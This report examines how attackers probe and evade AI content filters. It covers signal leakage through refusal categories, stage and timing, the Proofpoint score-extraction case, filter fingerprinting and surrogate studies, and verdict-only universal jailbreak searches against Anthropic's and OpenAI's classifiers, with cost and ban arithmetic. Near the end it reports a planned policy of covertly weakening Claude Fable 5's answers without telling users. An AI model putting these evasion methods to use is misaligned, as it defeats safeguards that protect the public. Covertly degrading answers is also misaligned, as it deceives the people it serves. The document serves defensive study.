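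The attacker varies the last byte of the made-up block until the server accepts the padding, which almost always means that the decrypted message ends in the byte 1. Suppose this happens when the attacker's byte is 75. The intermediate byte must then be 75 XOR 1, which is 74. If the corresponding byte in the real previous block was 34, the original character was 74 XOR 34, which is 104, the code for the letter h.

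Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding it takes about 128 tries on average. The attacker then sets the last byte so that it comes out as 2, and varies the one before it until the server accepts the ending 2 2. Decrypting a block of eight bytes this way takes 1,024 tries on average, and a message of 1,000 bytes takes 128,000, without the attacker ever learning the key. Guessing a whole block at once would mean choosing among 256⁸ possibilities, about 18 billion billion.

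A first guess succeeds once in 256 times, so by the counting argument the reply conveys only about 0.04 bits. The attack still needs few queries because the padding check lets the attacker finish one byte before starting on the next, so the guesses needed for the eight bytes add up instead of multiplying.

Vaudenay also compared how protocols handled bad padding. Version 1.0 of TLS, which protects web traffic, ended the session at the first padding error, so an attacker had one chance in 256 of learning the last byte and one in 65,536 of learning the last two. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, only sent a warning and kept the session open, because phones of the time had too little power to keep starting new ones. SSL 3.0 returned the same error for bad padding and for a failed authenticity check, but Vaudenay thought it debatable whether that stopped attackers from telling the two apart.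 Servers using IPSEC, another protocol, logged the error and discarded the message without replying, though Vaudenay argued that even the lack of a reply could give an attacker one bit of information.

Identical messages turned out not to be enough. In February 2003 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, warned of timing-based attacks on the same kind of encryption in SSL and TLS. On a mailing list discussing the warning, Zully, in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, pointed readers to work by John Black and Hector Urtubia, who had found that several popular padding schemes were all vulnerable to Vaudenay's attack.

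Vaudenay recommended checking a message's authenticity before its padding, so that a forged message is rejected before it reaches the check that leaks information. AI services can't copy this remedy, because a chatbot has to accept text from strangers and its filter has to judge whatever they send.

### How much each signal can carry

The table ranks the usual signals by the most bits each can carry, calculated with the counting argument. When a signal gives the reason for a flag, "not flagged" counts as one of the possible replies.

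| Signal | Example | Possible replies | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Flagged or not | 2 | 1 bit |
| One category | Three policy areas | 4 | 2 bits |
| Stopping stage | Input filter, model or output filter | 4 | 2 bits |
| Severity level | A scale from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| All matching categories | Any combination of three | 8 | 3 bits |
| Stopping point | An answer checked in 50 batches | 51 | 5.7 bits |
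| Coarse score | A whole number from 1 to 999 | 999 | 10 bits |
| Fine score | 16 significant digits | Very many | Over 50 bits |

The bit count is only an upper limit on how much a signal reveals, and two signals with similar limits can differ a great deal in usefulness. Unlike categories, severity levels have an order, so a prober can use them to tell whether a change was a step in the right direction.

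Suppose the toy filter, which scores a request as 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* and flags anything above 5, also reported a severity level from 1 to 5, with each level covering two points of the score. The request (3, 4) scores 3.4 and gets level 2. If an outsider raises *a* alone in small steps, the request reaches level 3 at *a* = 4, an increase of 1. If they raise *b* alone, it reaches level 3 at *b* = 5.5, an increase of 1.5. This shows that *a* has 1.5 times the weight of *b*. With verdicts alone, the outsider had to cross the decision boundary to learn this. With severity levels, they can find the slope of the boundary without any flagged queries, because every request scores well below 5. They would still need a few flagged queries to find the threshold.

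Category labels are usually less useful to an attacker than the table suggests, because the attacker can predict them. Someone who keeps asking about viruses and gets flagged already expects the label to be "biology". If that guess is right 99% of the time, the label adds about 0.08 bits of information to the verdict. The same label can surprise an honest user who asked for help with a spreadsheet.

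### Which stage, how long, which model

An attacker usually can't predict which stage will stop a request. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of access to a service with several filters. With separable access, an attacker can run each component alone. With semi-separable access, the attacker must send every request through the whole system but can tell which component stopped it. With inseparable access, the attacker sees only that the system refused.

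A difference in refusals, error codes or timing works like a padding oracle, because it lets an attacker check each part of a guess separately. A combination lock with three dials of 100 positions has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief needs at most 300 tries.

McKenzie and colleagues tested attacks on a system they built from open models, with one filter on the input and another on the output. An existing attack that ignored the filters succeeded on none of a set of plainly harmful requests. An attack that used information about which stage had stopped a request succeeded on 71% of them. When the researchers assumed that this information was hidden and prepared the attack on their own substitute system, it succeeded on 33%.

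The gap between 71% and 33% doesn't cleanly measure how much the stage signal helps an attacker, because the two attacks were prepared differently. For the second, the researchers picked the best candidates by trying them on the target's separate components, which saved time but is more than a true outsider could do. They also set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high, so a usable service might have stopped fewer attacks in both tests.

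Hiding the stage may also push attackers toward a method that leaves fewer traces for an operator to notice. The published settings of the first attack imply about 262,000 verdicts for one run against the input filter (1,024 rounds, with 16 candidates tried on 16 requests in each), and that much traffic should stand out. The second attack searched offline and needed only about 40 queries to the target for each harmful request.

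Timing can reveal which stage refused a request, even when the refusals look identical. An input filter can refuse before the main model writes anything, while an output filter has to wait for some text. Suppose the two refusal times differ by 200 milliseconds on average, and other delays vary with a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds. An outsider who knows the usual delay for each stage and averages 22 repeats will identify the right stage 99% of the time. If the difference is only 20 milliseconds, that takes about 2,200 repeats. A rate limit therefore helps hide small timing differences but does almost nothing to hide large ones.

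In the two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the roughly 10% of exchanges that reach the stronger classifier may take longer, which would reveal that they had been escalated. To hide the difference, Anthropic would have to run the stronger classifier on every exchange, using ten times as much compute at that stage, or delay the other 90%.

When a service falls back to a less capable model and names the model that answered, an outsider who asked for a different model knows that something intervened. Without the name, they could try to judge from the quality of the answer, which is slower and less certain. Honest customers would have to make the same judgement. Anthropic hid one safeguard in 2026 and later made it visible.

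### Scores in email headers

The best-documented leak of scores from a commercial filter involves email. Proofpoint, a company that screens mail for other organisations, added a header called X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details to messages it had checked. Headers are lines of technical data that travel with an email, and most mail programs hide them. This one contained the spam engine's scores for the message, and customers used it to see in their own systems how their mail had been scored.

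The scores reached outsiders through bounce messages. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, and Proofpoint passed the message on to the customer's mail server, that server could return it to the sender with the scores still in the header. Anyone could therefore send an email and read its score.

Pearce and Landers (2019) built a copy of the scoring model from such data and published the code as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, to accompany a talk at the security conference DerbyCon. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* summarises the method. The header held several scores, and the researchers chose "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, then searched the copy offline for words that raised or lowered it.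 Emails they wrote using what they learned got better scores from the real filter.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) registered the flaw in March 2020. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) covers versions of Proofpoint Email Protection through 8 September 2019 and attributes the flaw to the collection of scores from email headers.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem a low 3.7 out of 10. The company objected that most of its customers also used a newer engine, which updates in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy built from one batch of scores wouldn't match it. It added that it changed its spam rules every five minutes, that the engine played no part in detecting viruses, and that "mlxlogscore" was an interim number the product did not use directly to block spam.

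The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a prober doesn't need the number that decides the verdict, only one that rises and falls with it, and Pearce and Landers picked theirs for that reason. The objection about the newer engine is stronger, since copying one component reveals little about a system that combines several. Neither side published how closely the copy matched the original or how many emails got past a fully configured system, so the case demonstrates a method but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

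Proofpoint relied on customers to fix the problem by changing their settings. It recommended that they reject mail to non-existent recipients immediately, so that no bounce would carry the header back. Customers could also stop adding the header to any message, which the company said had no effect on how well the product worked. The scores in the header were only for people to read. Without them, an outsider could still have sent test emails and noted which ones landed in the junk folder, but in tests by Tramèr and colleagues, extracting a model from verdicts alone took 20 to 100 times as many queries as with scores.

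### What current services return

Operators of AI services now document their signals openly, and they give developers a good deal more than a yes or a no.

When a filter fires, Anthropic's developer API returns a marker inside a normal response, not an error. When Claude Fable 5 launched, the marker came with one field for the category, which could be offensive cybersecurity, biology, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and another for a one-sentence explanation (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also has a field that lists every category a request triggered.

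The same guide says that the model's own refusals can carry the same marker, and that it is the category that identifies a filter. Anthropic's page on streaming says instead that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. The category can also be empty, in which case developers should treat the refusal as generic. The API therefore identifies the filter in most cases but not all.

Developers can ask Anthropic's API to pass blocked requests to another model automatically. The response then names the model that answered and lists the usage of each model that tried, but the category and explanation fields are empty. If the filter blocks an answer partway through, the user keeps the partial text and the next model continues from there, with a marker at the join that shows how far the answer got before the filter acted. Without this fallback, developers who stream the answer get the partial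 text first, then the category and explanation at the end of the stream.

Anthropic's own apps notify users when the model has switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that flags for cybersecurity, biology and the development of advanced language models lead to a fallback on at least one of the two models. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright. Whether a request leads to a fallback or a block therefore reveals something about the category that was flagged.

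Two details on that page make the verdicts harder for a prober to interpret. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can set them off. Anthropic also says it is working "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards. If those signals can change a verdict, two accounts may get different verdicts on the same request, and an attacker who pools results from many accounts will be mixing measurements of different boundaries.

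Billing can also help a prober narrow down why a request was refused. In June 2026, Anthropic charged nothing for the input of a request that a filter blocked before any output, so such probes were free. According to the later help page, it now charges for these refusals when the category is biology, reasoning extraction or language-model development, where it says false positives are rarest. The stated purpose is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". A prober who is refused without being charged can infer that the category was something else.

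OpenAI's interface gives less detail. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a single error code, "cyber_policy", for its models with advanced hacking abilities. Organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep can get the code for one suspicious request, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. Other organisations get it when their traffic has passed an undisclosed threshold and OpenAI has temporarily suspended their access. In that case the error results from accumulated requests, and a prober can't tell which of them counted. The page describes no fallback to another model, but it does warn that the same model name can lead to different models, depending on what access OpenAI has approved for a project.

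| Interface | What a flag looks like | Reason given | Model that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, no fallback | Refusal marker in a normal response | Category and explanation, sometimes empty | None, or partial text from the requested model |
| Anthropic's API, with fallback | Answer from another model | None if the fallback succeeds | Named, with usage for each attempt |
| Anthropic's apps | Notice of a switch, or a block | Possible types listed on a help page | Named on the answer |
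| OpenAI's API, no data kept | Error on the single request | Cybersecurity | No fallback |
| OpenAI's API, other customers | Error after access is suspended | Cybersecurity, for accumulated traffic | No fallback |

The rows for OpenAI cover only its cybersecurity checks. A prober learns most from the first row, which can identify the filter, the policy area and, in a streamed answer, where the answer stopped. A prober learns least from the last row, perhaps one bit from a whole run of queries.

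Outside testers also depend on these fields. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives the refusals more weight. Artificial Analysis ran models with public parameters on its own machines without any filter, so their refusals can only come from the model. It tested commercial models through their makers' APIs, where filters are active and a refusal can come from either the model or a filter. The article therefore treats refusals by the API and refusals by the model separately. A ranking that merged them would partly compare models against filters.

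*RefusalBench*, which tested 19 models on biology questions in May 2026, shows how large that effect can be. With identical wording, the models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the questions. The company behind a model predicted refusal, but its country of origin did not. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API, though this estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 6 to 78 after allowing for the small number of models. Because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, one for safety policy, the paper attributes the difference to the route of access rather than the models' parameters.

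### Refusals that all look alike

McKenzie and colleagues would rather attackers didn't see most of what these interfaces return. When they wrote, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and outsiders could infer the same for GPT-5 from side signals over several queries. They argue that attacking the components one after another fails if the attacker can't tell which one is blocking requests.

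Operators should make all refusals look similar, whichever part of the system produced them. For example, the main model can write the refusal when a filter fires, so that the wording doesn't reveal the source. Operators should also run every request through all the stages, even after an early one has flagged it, so that the delay doesn't reveal the source either. This adds little computation for ordinary traffic. If filters flag one request in 2,000, as in the latest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the operator generates one answer in 2,000 that it then discards. An attacker who sends mostly forbidden requests would use more computation, since the service would now fully process each of them.

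The other two recommendations concern attackers who prepare on a substitute system. Operators should not release their filters, or close relatives of them, as public models or separate moderation services. They should also build filters that differ from anything an attacker can download, for instance by training on private data. Closing a moderation service has a drawback, though, because outside developers may use it to screen their own products.

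McKenzie and colleagues concede that total opacity is hard to achieve, and cite timing attacks on RSA encryption as a precedent. Similarly, with the padding error, identical messages hid the difference only until attackers began measuring response times.

Developers have practical reasons to want safeguards to be visible. Bricken and colleagues warn that resending a refused request to the same model only produces another refusal, because the forbidden passage is still in the conversation. A program that can't recognise a filter's refusal may retry forever. A filter that cuts an answer short can leave half a command, which the developer's program can't read. A company that doesn't know which model replied will misjudge both its costs and the quality of its product.

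People whom the filter flags by mistake often have only the stated reason to help them work out what happened. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that benign technical work sometimes triggers Fable 5's filters, and OpenAI says it may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Researchers in security and the life sciences can apply to Anthropic for verified access, and OpenAI takes appeals from customers who need access back before a seven-day restriction ends. But a biologist who gets the same vague apology the model writes when it declines a question as distasteful has no reason to apply for verified access. Someone whose request was flagged because of an attached file might never work out what went wrong.

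Honest users and attackers want different information from a refusal. Honest users mostly need the policy area, which an attacker can usually guess. Attackers mostly want to know which part of the system refused, but a biologist doesn't need that information. As a compromise, an operator could attach a policy area to every refusal, including those the model writes itself, and never disclose which part refused. Fallback to another model would also have to hide this. Only a filter's refusal currently triggers fallback on Anthropic's API, so the switch reveals that a filter refused.

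Nobody has published a test comparing one service with and without informative refusals. There is indirect evidence that a strong filter can remain effective even when it discloses why it blocked a request. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research group where most of the STACK team works, tested four leading models and estimated what it would cost to make each one assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the group ran, and that the group found no universal method below an estimated $14,000. Fable 5's API named the blocking category throughout the tests. But FAR.AI published these results before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, so the filter it tested was broader and left attackers few gaps to find.

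## Tests on language-model filters

Researchers have tried to identify, extract and evade the filters that guard language models. Identification worked perfectly in a small test. The best-known extraction result probably doesn't concern a filter. Evasion worked against two of the strongest filters in use, but under conditions an ordinary attacker would not have.

### Recognising a filter by its mistakes

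Yang and colleagues' false-positive test uses harmless texts that only one filter flags. Anyone who has a filter's parameters can search for such texts on their own computer. The researchers did this for four filters that are free to download (WildGuard, LlamaGuard, LlamaGuard2 and LlamaGuard3), starting from simple questions and preparing 50 texts for each filter.

The researchers then built eleven test services for each of two chatbots, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Ten of the eleven each had a different filter, and one had none. Six of the ten filters were not among the candidates, including GPT-4o instructed to act as a filter. Input filters read the test text directly. To reach output filters, the researchers asked the chatbot to repeat the text in its answer.

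The decision rule compares two refusal rates. Let *r* be the share of the 50 texts that the service refuses, and *r*ₜ the share that the candidate filter flags when the researchers run it alone. The match score is

(min(*r*, *r*ₜ) / *r*ₜ)²

and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. Because of the square, the service has to refuse at least 71% as often as the filter flags. The WildGuard texts scored 1.00 on the Llama 3.1 service that had WildGuard on its input and at most 0.05 on the others.

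Accuracy was 100% for all four candidates, with both chatbots and in both positions. It stayed at 100% on 36 more services that combined different input and output filters. The chatbot's own refusals hardly interfered, because the test texts were unlikely to trigger them.

The perfect score means less here because only one of the eleven services contained WildGuard, so a test that always answered "no" would have been right ten times out of eleven. The wide gap between 1.00 and 0.05 is better evidence. Other gaps were narrower. In the output-side test for LlamaGuard2, a service running its successor, LlamaGuard3, scored 0.44, not far below the threshold.

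The test identifies a family of filters more reliably than an exact version. Two of the ten filters, AegisDefensive and AegisPermissive, are adapted versions of LlamaGuard, and they scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the LlamaGuard texts. Yang and colleagues count these matches as correct because they also set out to detect derivatives. The scores also show that a filter's odd mistakes can survive retraining by somebody else, though it is unknown how much retraining would remove them. The effect of changing the threshold is also unknown, because the researchers ran every filter at its default settings.

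An outsider could identify a service's filter with very few queries. In one set of runs, the service that used LlamaGuard3 refused the LlamaGuard3 texts 66% of the time, while services with three other filters refused them at most 4% of the time. Three refusals out of five texts would be about 560 times as likely from LlamaGuard3 as from a filter that refuses 4% of them, assuming the outcomes are independent. Three flagged queries would not trigger a ban on a service that bans users after ten.

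The test's main limit is that the outsider needs the candidate filter's parameters. Yang and colleagues exclude filters made of fixed rules and call fully closed filters a harder, separate problem. They cite research in which attacks tailored to a known filter beat attacks made without that knowledge, but they did not run a tailored attack against the services whose filters they had identified. A filter's owner could also use the test to find out who is running a copy without permission.

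This method cannot be used on the filters that guard the most capable models. The current system that Cunningham and colleagues describe takes 55% of its final score from a probe (a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity) and 45% from a separate classifier. Neither part can be downloaded, so an outsider who wanted to study such a filter offline would have to build a copy from its responses.

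### A copy of what?

Yao and colleagues tried to copy the hidden safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by probing the models. They report a surrogate that matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. If the same were true of the filters themselves, hiding a filter's parameters would protect very little.

The surrogate was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public language model. Its prompts came from one public collection of attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules (3,600 for training and 400 for testing) and another of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions (4,200 and 800). After the surrogate replied to a prompt, the researchers sent both the prompt and the reply to the commercial chatbot and asked it to rate the reply from 0 to 6. Training pushed the surrogate toward replies with higher ratings. New training prompts came from the cases where the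 surrogate and the original differed most.

This procedure does not record a filter's decision. The rating is the chat model's written assessment of somebody else's reply. A filter may also have processed the exchange, but the researchers could not separate its effect from the model's. The procedure would run the same way on a chatbot with no filter.

The researchers also supplied some of the rules that the surrogate learned. Their rating instructions list nine kinds of harmful prompt and give the highest marks to firm refusals, so a surrogate trained on ratings from any competent chatbot would learn to refuse such prompts. The other half of the marks depends on how closely the reply resembles what the chatbot would have said. That half carries information about the particular service, but mostly about how its main model words its replies. A simple control would have been to run the procedure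 on a public model with no filter and see whether the match was just as high.

A second problem with the 0.92 figure is that Yao and colleagues measured rule matching on a multiple-choice benchmark covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. A filter that blocks requests doesn't answer multiple-choice questions about ethics, so the benchmark compares the surrogate's values with the chat model's. Yao and colleagues also don't report how well the surrogate matched before training, and chatbots from different companies probably already agree on most such questions.

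Even on real verdicts, 92% agreement could arise without any copying. If two unrelated filters each judge 96% of prompts correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong, and so give the same verdict, on 0.96² + 0.04², or about 92%, of prompts.

The toxicity results come closer to what a filter does, and there the copies look much worse. The researchers had other models rate how harmful each system's replies were, with lower scores being safer. These are the scores on the first collection, from two of the three raters:

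| Service copied | LlamaGuard's rating: original | LlamaGuard's rating: copy | GPT-4o's rating: original | GPT-4o's rating: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |

LlamaGuard rated the copy of ChatGPT eight times as toxic as ChatGPT itself, which scored 0.025. A simpler copying method did worse, scoring 0.254.

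On the second collection, GPT-4o rated all three copies as slightly safer than the originals. The $85 figure belongs to this more favourable setting. After 600 rounds of training on ChatGPT's ratings, the researchers' measure of learning progress reached 1.0 with GPT-4o as the judge, and it rose less with the other two raters. (As printed, their progress formula is upside down, and a copy that had gone only halfway would score 2. Their reported values climb toward 1, so they presumably calculated it the right way round.)

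Neither equal toxicity nor agreement on benchmark prompts would prove that two filters have the same boundary. The toy filter flags a request when 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* exceeds 5, and a competitor uses the same rule with the weights swapped. The two agree on every request that rates above 5 on both features or below 5 on both, so a benchmark made of blatant attacks and obviously innocent questions would show 100% agreement. Yet they disagree on a sixth of all possible requests, including the historian's question about smallpox. High agreement on clear cases shows only that each boundary lies somewhere between the two kinds of prompt, which an outsider would already know before testing.

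Yao and colleagues' other tests suggest that the surrogate depends a good deal on its training prompts. In a test of telling malicious prompts from benign ones, a surrogate trained on ChatGPT's ratings caught 85% of the malicious prompts in the first collection when its training prompts came from that collection, but 71.5% when they came from the other. A faithful copy of a single fixed filter should not vary that much with its training prompts.

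Yang and colleagues' method suggests a better check. People who build a surrogate have its parameters, so they can search for harmless texts that the surrogate wrongly flags and other filters pass. If the real service also refuses those texts, the surrogate has probably learned something specific to the hidden filter. Nobody seems to have run this check on a commercial service.

A poor copy may still help an attacker, as Papernot and others found with image classifiers. Reconnaissance would require that prompts that get past the surrogate also get past ChatGPT, but Yao and colleagues did not test this. Someone may be able to extract a leading company's filter, but this experiment doesn't show it.

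### Evasion with verdicts alone

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AISI, February 2026) reports an attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries for $330, and past OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries for $210. Each query revealed only whether the filter had flagged it.

Both attacks were universal, meaning one disguise worked on many forbidden questions, including ones the search had not used. The institute scored the answers to a set of harmful biology questions by checking for specific technical details. The average score was 75.6% with OpenAI's filter in place and 25.5% with Anthropic's, though the latter rose to 68% when the testers also refined how they asked the questions. The institute says the main models' own refusals are much easier to overcome, so the filters were the main obstacle.

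These totals are hundreds of times higher than the few thousand queries needed to disguise a photograph, but an attacker can reuse a universal disguise for every later question. The totals are also within a factor of about three of the 262,000 verdicts implied by the settings of McKenzie and colleagues' attack on an open filter.

The price of about a twentieth of a cent per query against Anthropic's filter excludes most of what an outsider would have to spend on the attack. The institute spent months researching and developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute acknowledges that Anthropic designed its filter to resist less skilled people with smaller query budgets.

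That defence of the filter is only partly convincing, because a skilled person has to find a universal disguise only once. If that person published it, people who could not have found it themselves could use it. The institute withheld its code, its attack texts and some details of the method for this reason. But the operator can also use a published disguise to retrain the filter to catch it, and the next attacker then has to find a new one.

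The most important condition is that the institute worked on accounts exempt from bans. It says repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. If the filter flagged half of the 660,000 queries, as it tends to when a search stays close to the boundary, and the operator closed each account at its tenth flag, the attacker would need roughly 33,000 accounts. A search with far fewer flagged queries, which Debenedetti and colleagues partly achieved for images, would require fewer accounts, but nobody has published such a search for text filters.

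Spreading the queries over many accounts would not make them look ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues' latest filter flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, so 660,000 such requests would produce about 330 flags, compared with the 330,000 assumed here. To lower the flag rate to 0.05%, the attacker would have to add about 660 million harmless queries, which would cost about $330,000 at the price the institute paid.

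The institute considers the attack very difficult to stop by improving the filter alone, because the method searches for whatever weakness the current filter has. It therefore recommends that operators use "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, as stateful detection does for images. The institute's example is banning accounts after repeated flags. It also recommends several layers of safeguards, so that getting past one that can be probed directly does not give an attacker access to the whole system.

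UK AISI gave both companies its results before publishing them. Both then developed countermeasures aimed at this attack and are working with the institute to test them. The institute doesn't describe the countermeasures or say how many queries the attack needs against them, so the published figures apply to the filters as they stood before the companies responded.

### Thousands of hours by hand

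Anthropic's filter had a strong record against people before the institute attacked it automatically. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first round in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on an early prototype. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal attack that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. (The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.)

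In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version of the filter to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The filter held for five days. By the end, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

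The institute's search sent only about twice as many queries as these 339 people combined. People testing by hand mostly get a refusal and have to guess why, while an automated search can use tiny differences among hundreds of thousands of verdicts. People do put more thought into each query, though, and the comparison leaves out the months that the institute spent on its method.

Anthropic's demonstration was easier for attackers than real use would be in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could update the filter and investigate users who kept setting it off. Neither the human test nor the institute's therefore measured how well a filter works when its operator responds to attacks.

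Cunningham and colleagues later ran the same kind of paid test on four successive designs. The table combines their results with the two earlier rounds:

| System tested | Effort | Universal attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demonstration | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline |
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 queries | Four |
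| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | One |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 queries | None by paid participants |
| Two-stage filter with a probe | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None |

They also counted "high-risk" vulnerabilities, which are attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The first of the four designs had 13, or 0.0187 per thousand queries, and the last had one, or 0.0051 per thousand queries. They describe the last design as the most robust system they tested.

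One vulnerability is too few to rank the designs with much confidence. If the last design were no better than the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage filter before it, they would find one or none nearly half the time.

Paid participants found no universal attack on the two-stage filter, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal attack therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than one would expect from the hours spent, at least against attackers who can automate.

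### Tests of deployed services in 2026

The institute's own testers usually report the time they need to break a system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the researcher who also led the February 2026 work, compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break, using a known public attack, and the second took more than seven hours. His team had broken every model it had tried. The same model could take five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful requests. Davies credits the improvement to targeted investment by the companies and says that smarter models were only slightly harder to break.

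This pattern continues with the newest models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in April 2026 the institute found a universal attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Within hours, it also had an attack on Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges, which it extended to longer tasks within days. Like the $330 figure, these times exclude the years the team had already spent on its methods.

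FAR.AI's cost test in July 2026, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, does not contradict this because it measured something different. In that test, described in the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried fixed combinations of 67 known techniques. They deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, and name the institute's attack as an example. Their estimate of at least $14,000 is therefore the price of finding a universal attack with their toolkit's random search, and an attacker with a better method could pay much less.

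It is also a statistical lower bound. The group tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. When none works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and the bound reflects how long a search might take at that rate. On the other two models, the same search found 63 universal attacks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When experts chose the combinations, 500 attempts produced 385 universal attacks on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

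Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which disguising a request no longer makes the answer worse as models become more capable. This weakens an earlier reassurance about evasion, since operators of the strongest models can't count on that loss of quality.

The test ran against deployed models, so it comes closest to real conditions. Its first stage alone tried 1,500 attacks on each of 40 harmful requests, sending 60,000 prompts to each model. Any operator who monitors accounts should notice that volume. Yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the group's announcement, does not mention bans, so it is unclear whether the operators exempted the accounts, noticed nothing, or noticed but didn't act.

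No published test from 2026 appears to measure the effort an attack takes with bans and account limits switched on. Such a test would have to count lost accounts as well as queries, and the tester would have to open accounts as an attacker does, without the company's help. It would probably break the company's terms of use unless the company agreed in advance, and a company that had agreed might watch more closely than usual.

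The remaining evidence is a handful of disputed reports from live services. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal attack that got GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted attack in FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks. It also says that an alleged narrower attack led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 days after launch.

Anthropic contested a claimed bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the company said that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards. It examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. Those may have come from a fallback model, in which case the researcher mistook flagged requests for successful ones. Anthropic said the rest contained only general, public information, and that a wider review of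 recent use had found no sign of anyone getting truly dangerous material past the safeguards. Only Anthropic has the logs that could confirm this.

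## What operators report about hiding signals and limiting accounts

Only the companies that run AI services can see who probes their filters, how often, and from how many accounts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal about which verdicts they show to users and how they treat accounts with too many flags, though they published some of it only after users complained.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

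Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and differs mainly in its extra filters. When a filter flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

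Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier language models differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document released with the model. Users would get no notice and no fallback. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or slightly adjusting the model's parameters. The targets included work on systems for training new models and on AI chip design. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

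The customers in that small group would have encountered the safeguard often. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If those organisations used the model ten times as heavily as the average customer, the share would have been about 3%.

Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical safeguard would also stop people willing to break the terms. The company worried that other developers would build equally dangerous systems without similar protections.

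Objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected them for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models who writes Interconnects, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was obstructing elsewhere.

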